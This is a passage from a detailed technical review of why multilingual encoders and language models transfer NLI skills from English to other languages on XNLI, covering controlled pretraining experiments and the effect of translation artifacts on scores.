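The amount of text matters most for languages that have little of it. The two languages with under 10 GB are far behind, but Russian has five times as much text as Spanish and its gap is twice as large. LASER's figures look similar. Its three weakest languages are Urdu, Swahili and Hindi, the only ones in XNLI with fewer than a million translated sentences. Urdu has the most of the three but does worst.

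The effect of similarity to English is harder to judge from XNLI, because the languages with little text are also unlike English. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (Turc, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Lauscher and colleagues that found strong correlations between transfer and how close two languages are in syntax and morphology. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether the number of shared subwords matters. LASER's small losses in Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese suggest that distance from English does little to hinder transfer once a model has trained on millions of translations.

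A large gap could also come from a model that processes the language poorly or from bad test items, rather than from poor transfer. Turc and colleagues use a ratio to separate poor transfer from these other causes. They divide a model's accuracy in a language after English training by its accuracy after training on a machine translation of the same data into that language.

| English training as % of target-language training | Thai | Swahili | Turkish | Hindi | Urdu | Average of 15 |
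|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 80.5 | 81.2 | 89.0 | 89.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| mT5 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 95.6 |

mT5 is a multilingual model that Google pretrained on web text in 101 languages, and the version tested has an encoder about the size of mBERT's. The Urdu figure for mBERT is the surprising one. mBERT's raw gap in Urdu is 24.1 points, but training it in Urdu would recover only about 5% of its in-language score. Most of the gap therefore has some other cause, and XNLI's Urdu labels, 40% of which native speakers rejected in Agrawal and colleagues' sample, are an obvious suspect. In Swahili and Thai, by contrast, mBERT did lose nearly a fifth of what it could do. mT5 lost about 6% in all three languages. The ratio has a weakness of its own. Machine translation into Swahili or Urdu is worse than into French, which lowers the score after target-language training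 and makes transfer from English look better than it is.

### English as the language to train on

Researchers train on English mainly because MultiNLI is in English. Turc and colleagues tested that choice by fine-tuning mBERT and mT5 separately on each of the fifteen languages, using machine translations of MultiNLI for the fourteen non-English ones. They compared each language's average ratio with English's.

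| Advantage over English as the training language | German | Russian | Spanish | Bulgarian | Chinese | Thai | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −9.4 | −11.4 |
| mT5 | +2.2 | +2.5 | +1.4 | +3.0 | +2.8 | +0.5 | −0.7 |

These are percentage points of the ratio, so German's +2.0 means that training in German recovers an additional 2% of a language's own score compared with training in English. The gain is small but surprising, because the German data were machine-translated from the English data, which may have introduced errors. With mBERT, training in German beat training in English for every target language except English and Swahili. On a translated question-answering test, however, mT5 did better when trained in English than in German or Russian.

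Machine translation itself did not cause the advantage of German, Spanish and Russian. Turc and colleagues tested whether it helps, for example by adding noise that keeps a model from memorising its training data. They trained on the professionally translated XNLI test set and on their own machine translations of it. German's advantage was 1.2 points with human translations and 0.6 with machine translations, Spanish's 1.5 and 1.4, and Russian's 0.6 and 0.7. However, both kinds of training data were translated, as is every XNLI test set except the English one. The experiment can't exclude the possibility that training on translated text of either kind better prepares a model for translated tests.

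Hindi and Urdu are closely related and share much everyday vocabulary, but they use different scripts. When Turc and colleagues trained mBERT on Hindi and tested it on Urdu, it reached 102.2% of the score it got after training on Urdu. For mT5, the figure was 99.5%. Poor Urdu translations may partly explain these results. But since the two languages have few written strings in common, the transfer did not depend mainly on matching text.

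### Large language models and newer encoders

Researchers can test large language models on XNLI by fine-tuning them on English pairs, as with an encoder, or by describing the task in a prompt. The following figures are from 2025, with XLM-R's for comparison. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Accuracy (%) | English | Spanish | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
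| XLM-R (2019), fine-tuned | 89.1 | 85.1 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| mmBERT base, fine-tuned | 85.9 | 81.2 | 76.2 | 71.1 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | – | – | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 | – |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, fine-tuned | – | – | 80.5 | 76.1 | 66.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, best prompt | 69 | 69 | – | 64 | 57 | 73 |

None of the newer models beats XLM-R in any of these languages, although Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo are about 15 and 22 times its size. They came close in Vietnamese and Hindi but were 4 to 7 points behind in Urdu. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned them on 100,000 English pairs, a quarter of MultiNLI, and more data might have helped.

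Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *mmBERT*, trained an encoder on three trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages. In their tests it averaged 77.1% on XNLI, against 74.6% for the smaller version of XLM-R, which is closer to it in size. But its accuracy drops about as much from English to other languages. It loses 14.8 points in Hindi and 11.4 in Arabic, while Conneau and colleagues measured losses of 13.4 and 12.0 for the smaller XLM-R in 2019. Marone and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, which averaged 69.0%.

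The prompted results are much noisier. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 250 items per language, so chance alone could move a score by five or six points either way. For each language they tried twelve prompts, translating different parts into English, and the table gives the best of the twelve, which inflates every score. That is probably why Swahili appears to beat English. Their comparison of the best prompt with one written entirely in the target language is more informative. It implies that GPT-3.5-turbo scored roughly 58% with the all-Spanish prompt, 46% in Swahili, 40% in Hindi and 38% in Thai. The Hindi and Thai scores are not far above guessing.

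GPT-3.5-turbo is old, and none of these studies reports XNLI scores for the strongest models of 2025 or 2026. Marone and colleagues compare mmBERT with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on questions about Faroese texts. XNLI has become mainly a test for small encoders. In November 2026, *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) still used XTREME, a collection of multilingual tests that includes XNLI, to compare a 61-million-parameter encoder with older small models. It is therefore unclear from this literature how large the transfer gap on XNLI is for today's best models. These models surely read Swahili and Urdu far better than GPT-3.5-turbo did. But a prompted model has not learned MultiNLI's labelling habits from 400,000 examples, so where labels are as unreliable as XNLI's Urdu ones, a strong model could score below XLM-R even if it understood the items better.

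### What a high score leaves open

XLM-R scores 73.9% in Swahili. A classifier that ignored the premise would probably score in the fifties, so XLM-R must be comparing the two Swahili sentences in some way. It can't be relying mainly on direct reuse of English strings, because it scores higher in Greek (82.9%) and Chinese (80.2%), which share few strings with English, than in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet. The classifier has learned only from English vectors, so the encoder must be giving it Greek and Chinese vectors that are arranged at least partly like the English ones.

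An XNLI score doesn't measure how much of a sentence's meaning the model captures. BERT scored 84% on English MultiNLI but failed every HANS pair that swapped subject and object, so a model can reach 84% without tracking who did what to whom. XLM-R may well follow French sentence structure, but it could reach its French score of 84.1% using only word meanings, negation and how much of the premise the hypothesis repeats.

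A small gap is also weaker evidence of a single shared procedure than it seems. XLM-R answers 89.1% of the English items correctly and 84.1% of their French translations. If it reasons the same way in both languages, it should mostly get the same items right, and its results should differ on little more than 5% of them. But the same scores are possible if it is right in only one of the two languages on as many as 26.8% of the items. Accuracy tables can't distinguish these cases, but an item-by-item comparison of the model's answers could.

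The rise in scores from mBERT to XLM-R doesn't favour either explanation, because more Swahili text would help a model learn what Swahili sentences mean and would also help a shallow model recognise the Swahili for "not".

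## Controlled experiments on why multilingual encoders transfer

mBERT and XLM-R differ in size, training text, number of languages and length of training, so comparing their scores can't show which of these makes transfer possible. In 2019, researchers began to pretrain small models from scratch and change one ingredient at a time. The usual recipe has four steps.

1. Pretrain an encoder on raw text in English and one other language, without translations or labels.
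2. Pretrain a second encoder in the same way except for one change, such as removing every string that the two languages share.
3. Fine-tune both on English NLI pairs.
4. Test both on XNLI in the other language and compare the scores.

A model trained on only two languages has no third language that could act as a bridge between them. These models are small, most with 8 to 12 layers, and score well below XLM-R, so the useful figure is the difference in score between two models in the same study.

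### English in disguise

Pires and colleagues had suspected that names, numbers and other anchor points lead a model to represent different languages in one space during pretraining. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this idea with an invented language, Fake-English, in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*. They took English Wikipedia text and added the same large constant to the number that encodes each character. This turned "dog" into three symbols that appear in no other Wikipedia but left grammar, word frequencies and content unchanged. The model couldn't undo the shift by subtracting the constant because it receives only an arbitrary index for each subword, not the character numbers.

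K and colleagues pretrained one model on English and Spanish and another on Fake-English and Spanish, then repeated this with Hindi and with Russian in place of Spanish. They fine-tuned the Fake-English models on NLI examples in Fake-English. The lower rows of the table come from further experiments in which they also scrambled the pretraining text.

| XNLI accuracy (%) | Spanish | Russian | Hindi |
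|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 72.3 | 66.4 | 60.1 |
| Fake-English | 70.9 | 65.7 | 59.6 |
| Fake-English, 25% of word pairs swapped | 68.9 | 63.6 | 51.4 |
| Fake-English, 50% swapped | 65.5 | 59.7 | 48.3 |
| Fake-English, 100% swapped | 62.5 | 53.6 | 43.1 |
| Fake-English, other language reduced to word frequencies | 35.4 | 34.4 | 36.3 |

Removing every shared subword lowered XNLI scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points. On named entity recognition, the task Pires and colleagues had used, Spanish and Hindi did slightly better without shared subwords and Russian did 2.9 points worse. K and colleagues also pretrained a model on English and Fake-English together. After fine-tuning on Fake-English, it scored 78.0% on Fake-English and 77.5% on ordinary English.

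Fake-English shares no strings with Spanish or Hindi, yet it transfers 11.3 points better to Spanish than to Hindi. K and colleagues attribute the difference to structure, which they define as every property of a language that doesn't depend on its script. They admit that this definition is vague. The data may also contribute to the difference, because they used one gigabyte of Wikipedia text for Spanish but all of the Hindi Wikipedia, which was probably smaller, and XNLI's Hindi labels are unreliable.

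### Scrambled sentences

To test the role of word order, K and colleagues swapped random pairs of subwords within each pretraining sentence, in both languages, and left the fine-tuning and test sentences in their normal order. Even with the heaviest scrambling, accuracy was 62.5% in Spanish, but it fell much further in Hindi, to 43.1%. Some of the loss must come from scrambled pretraining text making the model worse in any language, but the results don't include the English scores that would show how much.

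For the last row of the table, K and colleagues replaced the Spanish, Russian or Hindi text with random words sampled by their frequency in that language. Accuracy dropped almost to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and they concluded that word frequencies alone don't contain enough information to align two languages. The experiment doesn't show this, because a model that has never seen a real Spanish sentence would do badly on Spanish NLI even if its Spanish and English word vectors were perfectly aligned.

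Chai, Liang and Duan (2022), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*, examined the components of language structure more carefully. Their models shared no subwords between languages, and they changed only the English text, in pretraining, fine-tuning and English testing. They first used an automatic parser to give English the word order of other languages, for example by putting verbs after their objects, as in Turkish. This changed XNLI scores in six target languages by about one point at most. Turkish rose from 72.5% to 73.3%.

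They then scrambled English in two ways. The first shuffles the parts inside each phrase, so that "Two dogs are running through a field" could become "are a field through running two dogs". The second shuffles all the words, which might give "field two are a through dogs running". Both methods reverse the order of about half of all word pairs, but only the first keeps words that belong together next to each other, a property that Chai and colleagues call composition.

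| XNLI accuracy (%) | English, Spanish model | Spanish | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal English | 84.0 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 69.5 |
| Phrases kept, order shuffled | 81.9 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 70.2 |
| Words shuffled freely | 70.5 | 39.8 | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| No pretraining | 56.7 | 34.3 | 35.2 | 34.4 |

Shuffling words within phrases lowered the Spanish score by less than two points and slightly raised the Hindi score. Shuffling words freely destroyed transfer. Chai and colleagues also tested conditions in between by breaking up a growing share of the phrases. Spanish still scored 74.2% with three quarters of them broken up, so a little phrase structure preserves much of the transfer.

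Chai and colleagues conclude that composition is the key to transfer. Their figures support this, but K and colleagues also scrambled words regardless of phrases and still got 62.5% in Spanish. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that K and colleagues scrambled both languages, while Chai and colleagues scrambled only one. A model given scrambled English and normal Spanish has to process two very different kinds of text, so it is less likely to process them alike. A classifier trained on scrambled English may also do poorly on Spanish in its normal order. Together, the two studies suggest that transfer depends on the two languages being organised in a similar way, and most languages probably share phrase structure.

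### Layers in common

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, removed shared strings by a different method. They put a language label in front of every vocabulary entry, so that "Paris" in English text and "Paris" in French text became unrelated items. To test how much of the network the two languages need to share, they also gave each language its own copy of the lower layers in some versions of their eight-layer encoder.

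| XNLI accuracy (%) | French | Russian | Chinese | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 | – |
| No anchor points | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 | −1.1 |
| Extra anchor points | 74.0 | 69.8 | 72.1 | +1.8 |
| Web text instead of Wikipedia for the other language | 74.2 | 65.8 | 66.5 | −1.4 |
| Separate embeddings and output layer | 72.7 | 63.6 | 60.8 | −4.5 |
| Separate layers 1–3 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 | −3.4 |
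| Separate layers 1–6 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 | −22.6 |
| Separate embeddings, output layer and layers 1–6 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 | −29.6 |

Removing the anchor points lowered scores by 1.1 points on average, which agrees with the Fake-English result. Separating the first six layers lowered them by 22.6 points and left Chinese only four points above chance, even though the two languages still had all their anchor points. Shared strings are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer in these encoders.

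Wu and colleagues hypothesize that shared layers matter because they apply the same matrices to every vector, whatever the language. English and French sentences describe similar things in similar ways, so predicting a hidden word takes much the same computation in either language. If the network places "dog" and "chien" close together, one set of weights can serve both, which leaves more capacity for everything else. When each language has its own six layers, this advantage disappears, because each set of layers can arrange its vectors differently and only the top two layers must process both languages.

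The 22.6-point figure probably overstates the effect. Wu and colleagues froze the language-specific layers during fine-tuning and trained only the shared ones, so only two layers could learn the task when six were separated. This may have weakened the classifier in English too, but the reported results cover only the three target languages. The French score was still 61.9%, far above chance, so two shared layers were enough for a fair amount of transfer to a language close to English.

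K and colleagues found that deeper models transfer better. They varied the number of layers while keeping the total number of parameters at roughly 135 million. A one-layer model trained on the task in Fake-English scored 66.6% in Fake-English and 45.0% in Russian. With 24 layers, the scores were 78.9% and 67.6%, so the gap shrank from 21.6 points to 11.3. The number of attention heads, the parallel units with which each layer compares words, made little difference.

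Anchor points still help, especially between distant languages. Wu and colleagues added more by replacing some words in the pretraining text with translations from a bilingual dictionary, which raised the Chinese score by 3.8 points. In *Subword Mapping and Anchoring across Languages*, Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2021) studied which strings make good anchors. Identical spelling is an unreliable guide, since "die" is an article in German and a verb in English, while "and" and "und" mean the same but are spelled differently. They extended an English BERT to five new languages. One version linked subwords with identical spelling, and another linked subwords that an alignment program identified as close in meaning. Linking by meaning instead of spelling raised XNLI accuracy from 70.0% to 74.2% in Spanish and from 45.8% to 62.3% in Arabic. Nearly all the gain came from linking words like "and"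 and "und". Unlinking false matches like "die" lowered accuracy in four of the five languages, perhaps because the model could already tell them apart from context.

### Aligning models that never met

Wu and colleagues also trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, with no shared text, vocabulary or parameters. They then looked for a linear map that would carry the vectors of one model onto those of another. If the columns of X are word vectors from the French model and the matching columns of Y are vectors for the English translations, the map W is the one that minimises

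‖WX − Y‖

subject to the condition that W preserves all lengths and angles. W can therefore rotate or reflect the whole cloud of French vectors but can't stretch it or move words individually.

Suppose the English model has "dog" at (1, 0) and "runs" at (0, 2), and the French model has "chien" at (0, 1) and "court" at (−2, 0). Rotating the French vectors 90 degrees clockwise maps both onto their English counterparts. If "court" were at (5, 5), no rotation could align both pairs. When a single rotation works for thousands of words, the two models must have arranged their vocabularies in much the same shape, though each was trained on text in its own language.

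Wu and colleagues learned the map from word pairs in 10,000 translated sentences. They trained an entity recogniser and a grammatical parser on the English vectors, then applied them to rotated vectors from the other models. The results were reasonable but below those of a model pretrained on both languages, except in parsing from English to French, where the aligned models did at least as well. Wu and colleagues concluded that joint pretraining brings together structures that would resemble each other anyway.

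This makes the Fake-English result much easier to explain. If English and Spanish text each push a model towards a similar arrangement of vectors, then a model that handles both with the same layers doesn't need shared names and numbers to align them. However, Wu and colleagues did not test the map on NLI. An entity recogniser mainly has to identify what kind of thing a word refers to, while an NLI classifier needs the relation between premise and hypothesis, and it remains unclear whether a French pair keeps that relation after rotation. They also needed translations to find the rotation, whereas joint pretraining finds an alignment without any.

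### How much text it takes

This kind of alignment requires enough pretraining text. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?*, pretrained BERT on Wikipedia text in XNLI's fifteen languages and compared it with two older methods, GloVe and Word2Vec, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. With 200,000 sentences per language, BERT was no better overall on XNLI than the older methods and was worse at matching words with their translations. With a million sentences per language, it was clearly better at both, while the older methods barely improved.

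Liu and colleagues also cut the pretraining text into pieces of 20 subwords, keeping the total amount the same, so that BERT could not learn from longer contexts. This sharply reduced alignment and transfer with a million sentences, but helped in several languages with 200,000. They infer that BERT aligns languages partly through patterns of words that occur together across long passages, and that it needs a lot of text to learn them. This may partly explain why Swahili improved so much when Conneau and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with web text.

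mBERT's vectors for different languages are aligned but not identical. In *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020), a longer account of the same work, Liu and colleagues averaged mBERT's vectors over many sentences in each language. They then subtracted the English average from, say, the French average and added the result to the vectors of an English sentence partway through the network. mBERT began to output French words, most of them rough word-by-word translations of the input. An mBERT vector therefore seems to combine something like a meaning with a marker of the language, and the two are at least partly separable.

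### The same tests in GPT-style models

All the models discussed so far are encoders, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Most large language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each word from the words before it. Researchers have repeated the shared-vocabulary test on small autoregressive models and got very different results.

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 bilingual models the size of the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned them on English MultiNLI and tested them on XNLI. In one version the two languages shared all the subwords they naturally have in common, and in another they shared none. A third version kept only the half of the common subwords whose meanings were most alike, and a fourth kept only the other half.

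| XNLI accuracy (%) | Spanish | German | Chinese | Arabic | Turkish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All common subwords shared | 74.6 | 69.4 | 63.3 | 61.3 | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| Half with most similar meanings | 74.0 | 70.0 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 49.3 |
| Half with least similar meanings | 74.6 | 69.3 | 55.9 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| None shared | 42.7 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 32.9 | 37.8 | 33.8 |

Without shared subwords, transfer nearly vanished, although English accuracy stayed between 75% and 78%. K and colleagues had found a drop of 1.4 points in Spanish from essentially the same change, while Kallini and colleagues found a drop of 32. Sharing only the subwords with the most similar meanings, which make up 10% to 20% of the running text, restored most of the transfer.

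Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, found something similar using a clone of English that, like Fake-English, had its own separate vocabulary. They trained GPT-2-style models on passages from books, assigning each passage to one of the two versions. With an even split, the model predicted text worse than an English-only model that had seen half as much, evidently because it had learned the two versions separately. When 90% of the passages were in one version, the model did much better on the rarer version than if it had trained on those passages alone, and the vectors of matching words moved closer together. Schäfer and colleagues could not establish that the same imbalance helps with real English and French.

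Nobody has fully explained why the encoders and the GPT-style models disagree. One possible reason is that encoder pretraining sometimes replaces a word with a random one. Wu and colleagues note that this word may come from the other language, so even a model with no shared strings occasionally sees foreign words in its sentences. But their version with separate embeddings drew random words only from the same language, and it still transferred with a loss of 4.5 points. The training text may also matter. Fake-English is a copy of English Wikipedia, so K and colleagues' English and Fake-English corpora may have contained the same articles, whereas Schäfer and colleagues never showed a passage in both versions. That might explain the disagreement on cloned languages, but not the gap between K and colleagues and Kallini and colleagues on Spanish. The direction of prediction may itself matter,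 but no experiment here varies it alone.

The encoder results on shared strings have therefore not held in GPT-style models, but the tests that contradict them used models with about 85 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. A larger model might align languages without shared subwords, or it might have enough capacity to represent each language separately.

In *Alignment without Transfer*, the largest controlled study in this group, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) pretrained 39 models with a billion parameters each, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They varied only the tokenizer, the program that splits text into subwords, so that in some versions the non-English language got many more vocabulary entries of its own. To measure alignment, they counted how often a sentence and its translation were each other's nearest neighbours.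 Giving the non-English language more entries raised alignment substantially in the lower half of the network. In the English–German models, the first layer at which at least 90% of sentences were matched with their translations moved from layer 13 to layer 10 of 16.

Transfer did not follow. Von Rad and colleagues defined it as the proportion by which adding English to the training text reduces a model's prediction error in the other language:

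transfer = (error of one-language model − error of two-language model) / error of one-language model

The choice of tokenizer changed this figure by less than half a percentage point on average. Adding English helped French most, did little for German and slightly harmed Arabic and Chinese. The figure measures text prediction, not NLI, and each configuration was trained only once. The results are still evidence against the assumption that better-aligned vectors automatically let a model use in one language what it learned in another. Von Rad and colleagues cite one earlier study that reports a positive correlation between alignment and transfer, but two others report that alignment can improve without transfer.

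### Aligned words and a shallow classifier

K et al., Wu et al. and Chai et al. all found that encoders transfer well without shared strings. This is strong evidence that such anchor points are not the main reason encoders like mBERT transfer. These results don't settle which of the remaining explanations is right, because Fake-English preserves every annotation artifact in MultiNLI. "Not" becomes an unfamiliar string of symbols that still predicts contradiction, and a hypothesis that repeats its premise still does. A classifier that relies on these cues could therefore transfer to Fake-English too.

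When the words were in random order, Chai and colleagues' models scored 70% to 71% on English, although such sentences don't show whether the judge paid the actor or the actor paid the judge. Some of that accuracy doesn't require pretraining, since a network with no pretraining scored 57%, close to the hypothesis-only baselines on MultiNLI. K and colleagues' Fake-English models scored between 59.6% and 70.9% in Spanish, Russian and Hindi, no higher than a model can reach in English without word order.

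The models that Chai and colleagues trained on normal English reached 78.1% in Spanish, so they were probably using more than single words. The phrase-shuffled models, which can't use the order of subject and object, still reached 76.4%, so at most a small part of the Spanish score depends on information that only normal word order supplies.

There is also little evidence so far that grammatical rules transfer as readily as word meanings. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) tested whether language models apply a syntactic rule learned from one language to a second, and found that they did so only to a small extent, even when the two languages shared their whole vocabulary. The encoder results could still be explained by a shallow classifier applied to well-aligned vectors.

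## What translation does to the scores

Translators handled XNLI's premises and hypotheses separately, which changed how many words the two sentences in a pair share. If a classifier relies on word overlap, part of the difference between its English and Swahili scores may come from the translated sentences rather than the model.

### A word that two sentences stop sharing

Take the premise "The doctor bought a car last week" and the hypothesis "The doctor bought a car", which is an entailment. A simple measure of overlap is

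overlap = hypothesis words that also occur in the premise / all hypothesis words

All five hypothesis words occur in the premise, so the overlap is 100%. Suppose one translator turns the premise into Spanish as "El médico compró un coche la semana pasada", and another, who hasn't seen the premise, turns the hypothesis into "El doctor compró un auto". Both translations are correct, since *médico* and *doctor* both mean "doctor", and *coche* and *auto* both mean "car". But the sentences now share only "el", "compró" and "un", so the overlap is 3/5, or 60%. A translator who saw both sentences would probably have written "El médico compró un coche" and kept the overlap at 100%.

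A Spanish reader would still call the pair an entailment, but a model fine-tuned on MultiNLI might not, because in its training data a hypothesis that repeats the premise usually follows from it. Translate-test may change the wording again, since a program translates the Spanish back into English, also one sentence at a time.

### Training on translated text

In 2020, Artetxe and colleagues tested this explanation by translating the training data as well. They compared the original MultiNLI with four altered versions. Two were English paraphrases made by back-translation, which means translating MultiNLI into Spanish or Finnish and back again. The other two were machine translations left in Spanish or Finnish. The systems translated premises and hypotheses independently but gave a repeated premise the same translation every time, so each version had the same number of distinct examples as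 the original and a model couldn't gain from seeing more variety.

They fine-tuned XLM-R on each version, five times with different random seeds, and tested it on the XNLI development sets.

| XLM-R accuracy (%), by training data | English | French | Urdu | Swahili | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.4 | 84.4 | 74.5 | 72.8 | 81.0 |
| English, via Spanish | 90.2 | 86.0 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
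| English, via Finnish | 89.5 | 86.0 | 78.1 | 75.2 | 83.2 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 89.9 | 85.7 | 76.8 | 75.5 | 82.9 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 90.2 | 85.9 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 83.4 |

The most surprising result is that the model trained on Finnish had the highest average, even though XNLI has no Finnish items. Its English score was almost unchanged, but its scores in all fourteen other languages rose, so the average gap between English and those languages fell from 10.0 points to 7.3.

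The gains were larger for translate-test. RoBERTa's average rose from 77.7% to 82.3% when it was trained on English that had been translated into Finnish and back. On test items machine-translated into English, XLM-R scored 80.5% when trained on machine-translated Finnish and 77.9% when trained on the original English. For XLM-R, the change from original to translated text lowered accuracy more than the change from Finnish to English.

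This also changes the explanation for why translate-train beat zero-shot transfer in earlier work. Artetxe and colleagues argue that the advantage comes from training on translated text, whatever the language, and not from learning the task in the test language, as researchers had assumed.

### A test set written in Spanish

If translation is responsible, training on translated text shouldn't help on an untranslated test. In 2020, Artetxe and colleagues knew of no such NLI test in a language other than English, so they made one. They took Spanish premises from five websites: a newspaper, an economics forum, a celebrity magazine, a literature blog and a consumer magazine. Native speakers wrote an entailment, a neutral sentence and a contradiction for each premise, giving 2,490 items, the size of XNLI's development set. Professional translators then put the set into English, whereas XNLI was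 translated from English.

| XLM-R accuracy (%), by training data | XNLI, written in English | XNLI, translated into Spanish | New set, written in Spanish | New set, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| English, via Finnish | 89.7 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 90.2 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 90.4 | 87.1 | 81.1 | 78.3 |

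Training on translated text raised scores by about one or two points on the translated tests. It made no clear difference on tests in their original language, since scores vary by about 0.3 points between runs. Even training in Spanish hardly helped on the test set written in Spanish.

The transfer gap also changed sign. The model that learned the task from original English scored 3.5 points *higher* in Spanish than in English on the new set. That allows a rough calculation. Suppose going from English to Spanish costs the model c points, and a translated test costs it t points whichever way the translators worked:

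XNLI: c + t = 90.5 − 85.5 = 5.0
New set: c − t = 77.5 − 81.0 = −3.5

Then c = 0.75 and t = 4.25, so translation of the test set would account for most of XLM-R's Spanish gap on XNLI. The calculation assumes that translation lowers accuracy by the same amount in both directions and on two sets with different writers and subjects, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Using a machine-translated English version of the new set, on which the model scored 78.5%, gives c = 1.25. Either way, the loss due to the language itself is small, but Spanish is among the easiest languages for XLM-R, so the result may not hold for Urdu or Swahili.

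### Too few entailments

XLM-R's wrong answers also fit the overlap explanation. When trained on the original English, it predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English items, close to the true share of one third, but for only 27.0% of the items in the other languages, where it predicted neutral for 37.8%. When trained on English that had been translated into Finnish and back, it predicted entailment for 33.1% of those items.

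Artetxe and colleagues then tried to remove this bias without retraining. A classifier scores each label and picks the one with the highest score, so they added a constant to each label's score and adjusted the constants for each language until the model predicted the labels in their true proportions. For example, if an item scored 1.9 for entailment and 2.1 for neutral, adding 0.4 to the entailment score alone would change the answer from neutral to entailment.

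Adding a constant to each of the three class scores raised XLM-R's average from 81.0% to 82.4%, and RoBERTa's translate-test average from 77.7% to 80.6%. XLM-R trained on back-translated data gained only 0.1 points, because it had little bias left to correct. Choosing the constants requires knowing the true class proportions in the test, which Artetxe and colleagues call a form of cheating, so the corrected scores are useful for diagnosis but aren't a fair measure of performance. Since the constants add no knowledge of any language, XLM-R had been losing at least 1.4 points on average only because it drew the line between entailment and neutral in the wrong place for translated text.

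They also ran the models on an existing set of English stress tests, which isolate particular difficulties.

| Accuracy on stress tests (%) | Antonyms | Numerical reasoning | Misleading word overlap | Misleading negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, original English | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 61.2 |
| XLM-R, English via Finnish | 60.6 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 64.6 |
| XLM-R, Finnish | 64.3 | 50.3 | 77.8 | 68.5 |

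Training on translated text made the models less dependent on overlap and negation words, but much worse at antonyms. A likely reason is that an antonym pair depends on two exact words, and translation often replaces one of them with a vaguer one. So the higher XNLI scores reflect a better fit to one kind of test, and don't mean that the models improved at inference in general.

Artetxe and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated the transfer gap on XNLI by attributing the whole difference between English and another language to a failure to generalise across languages. They also raise an objection to their own term, "translation artifacts". The high overlap in English entailments is usually considered a flaw, so the artifact could be in the English data, with translation removing some of it. The English score of 90.4% would then be too high, rather than the Swahili score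 of 72.8% being too low. The gap is overstated on either view, but the two views imply different estimates of how well XLM-R handles inference in Swahili. The stress tests give the objection some support, since models trained on translations relied less on overlap. But these models also did worse on antonyms, which shows that translation also removes things a model ought to learn.

### Translating the pair together

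If translating the two sentences separately causes the trouble, translating them together should fix it. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) tested this with translate-test, using NLLB, an open translation model from Meta. In each setting below, RoBERTa classified English translations of the same XNLI items.

| How the items got into English | RoBERTa's training data | Average accuracy (%) |
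|---|---|---|
| Translations released with XNLI in 2018 | Original | 76.8 |
| NLLB, one sentence at a time | Original | 79.9 |
| NLLB, adapted to NLI text, one sentence at a time | Original | 80.8 |
| NLLB, adapted, premise and hypothesis together | Original | 83.8 |
| NLLB, adapted, premise and hypothesis together | Original plus back-translated | 85.9 |

Translating the two sentences of a pair together scored three points higher than translating each one alone with a similarly adapted system. The Hindi or Thai sentences were the same in both cases, so any information that joint translation recovered must already have been in them. With DeBERTa, a stronger English model, joint translation reached 86.7%, compared with 80.1% for XLM-R with zero-shot transfer and 84.3% for XLM-R with translate-train.

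These gains are ambiguous in the same way as before. The adapted translator was trained on MultiNLI pairs, so it may have learned that a hypothesis tends to reuse the premise's words. If so, restoring the overlap would also restore a cue that helps RoBERTa guess the label.

The translators of MLQA, a multilingual question-answering test, saw the sentence containing the answer when they translated each question. In 2020 experiments by Artetxe and colleagues, back-translated training data gave no clear improvement on these human translations, but it helped a little when a program had translated questions and passages separately. The damage from translation therefore seems to depend on the procedure rather than being unavoidable.

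### Errors in the Hindi, Urdu and Swahili items

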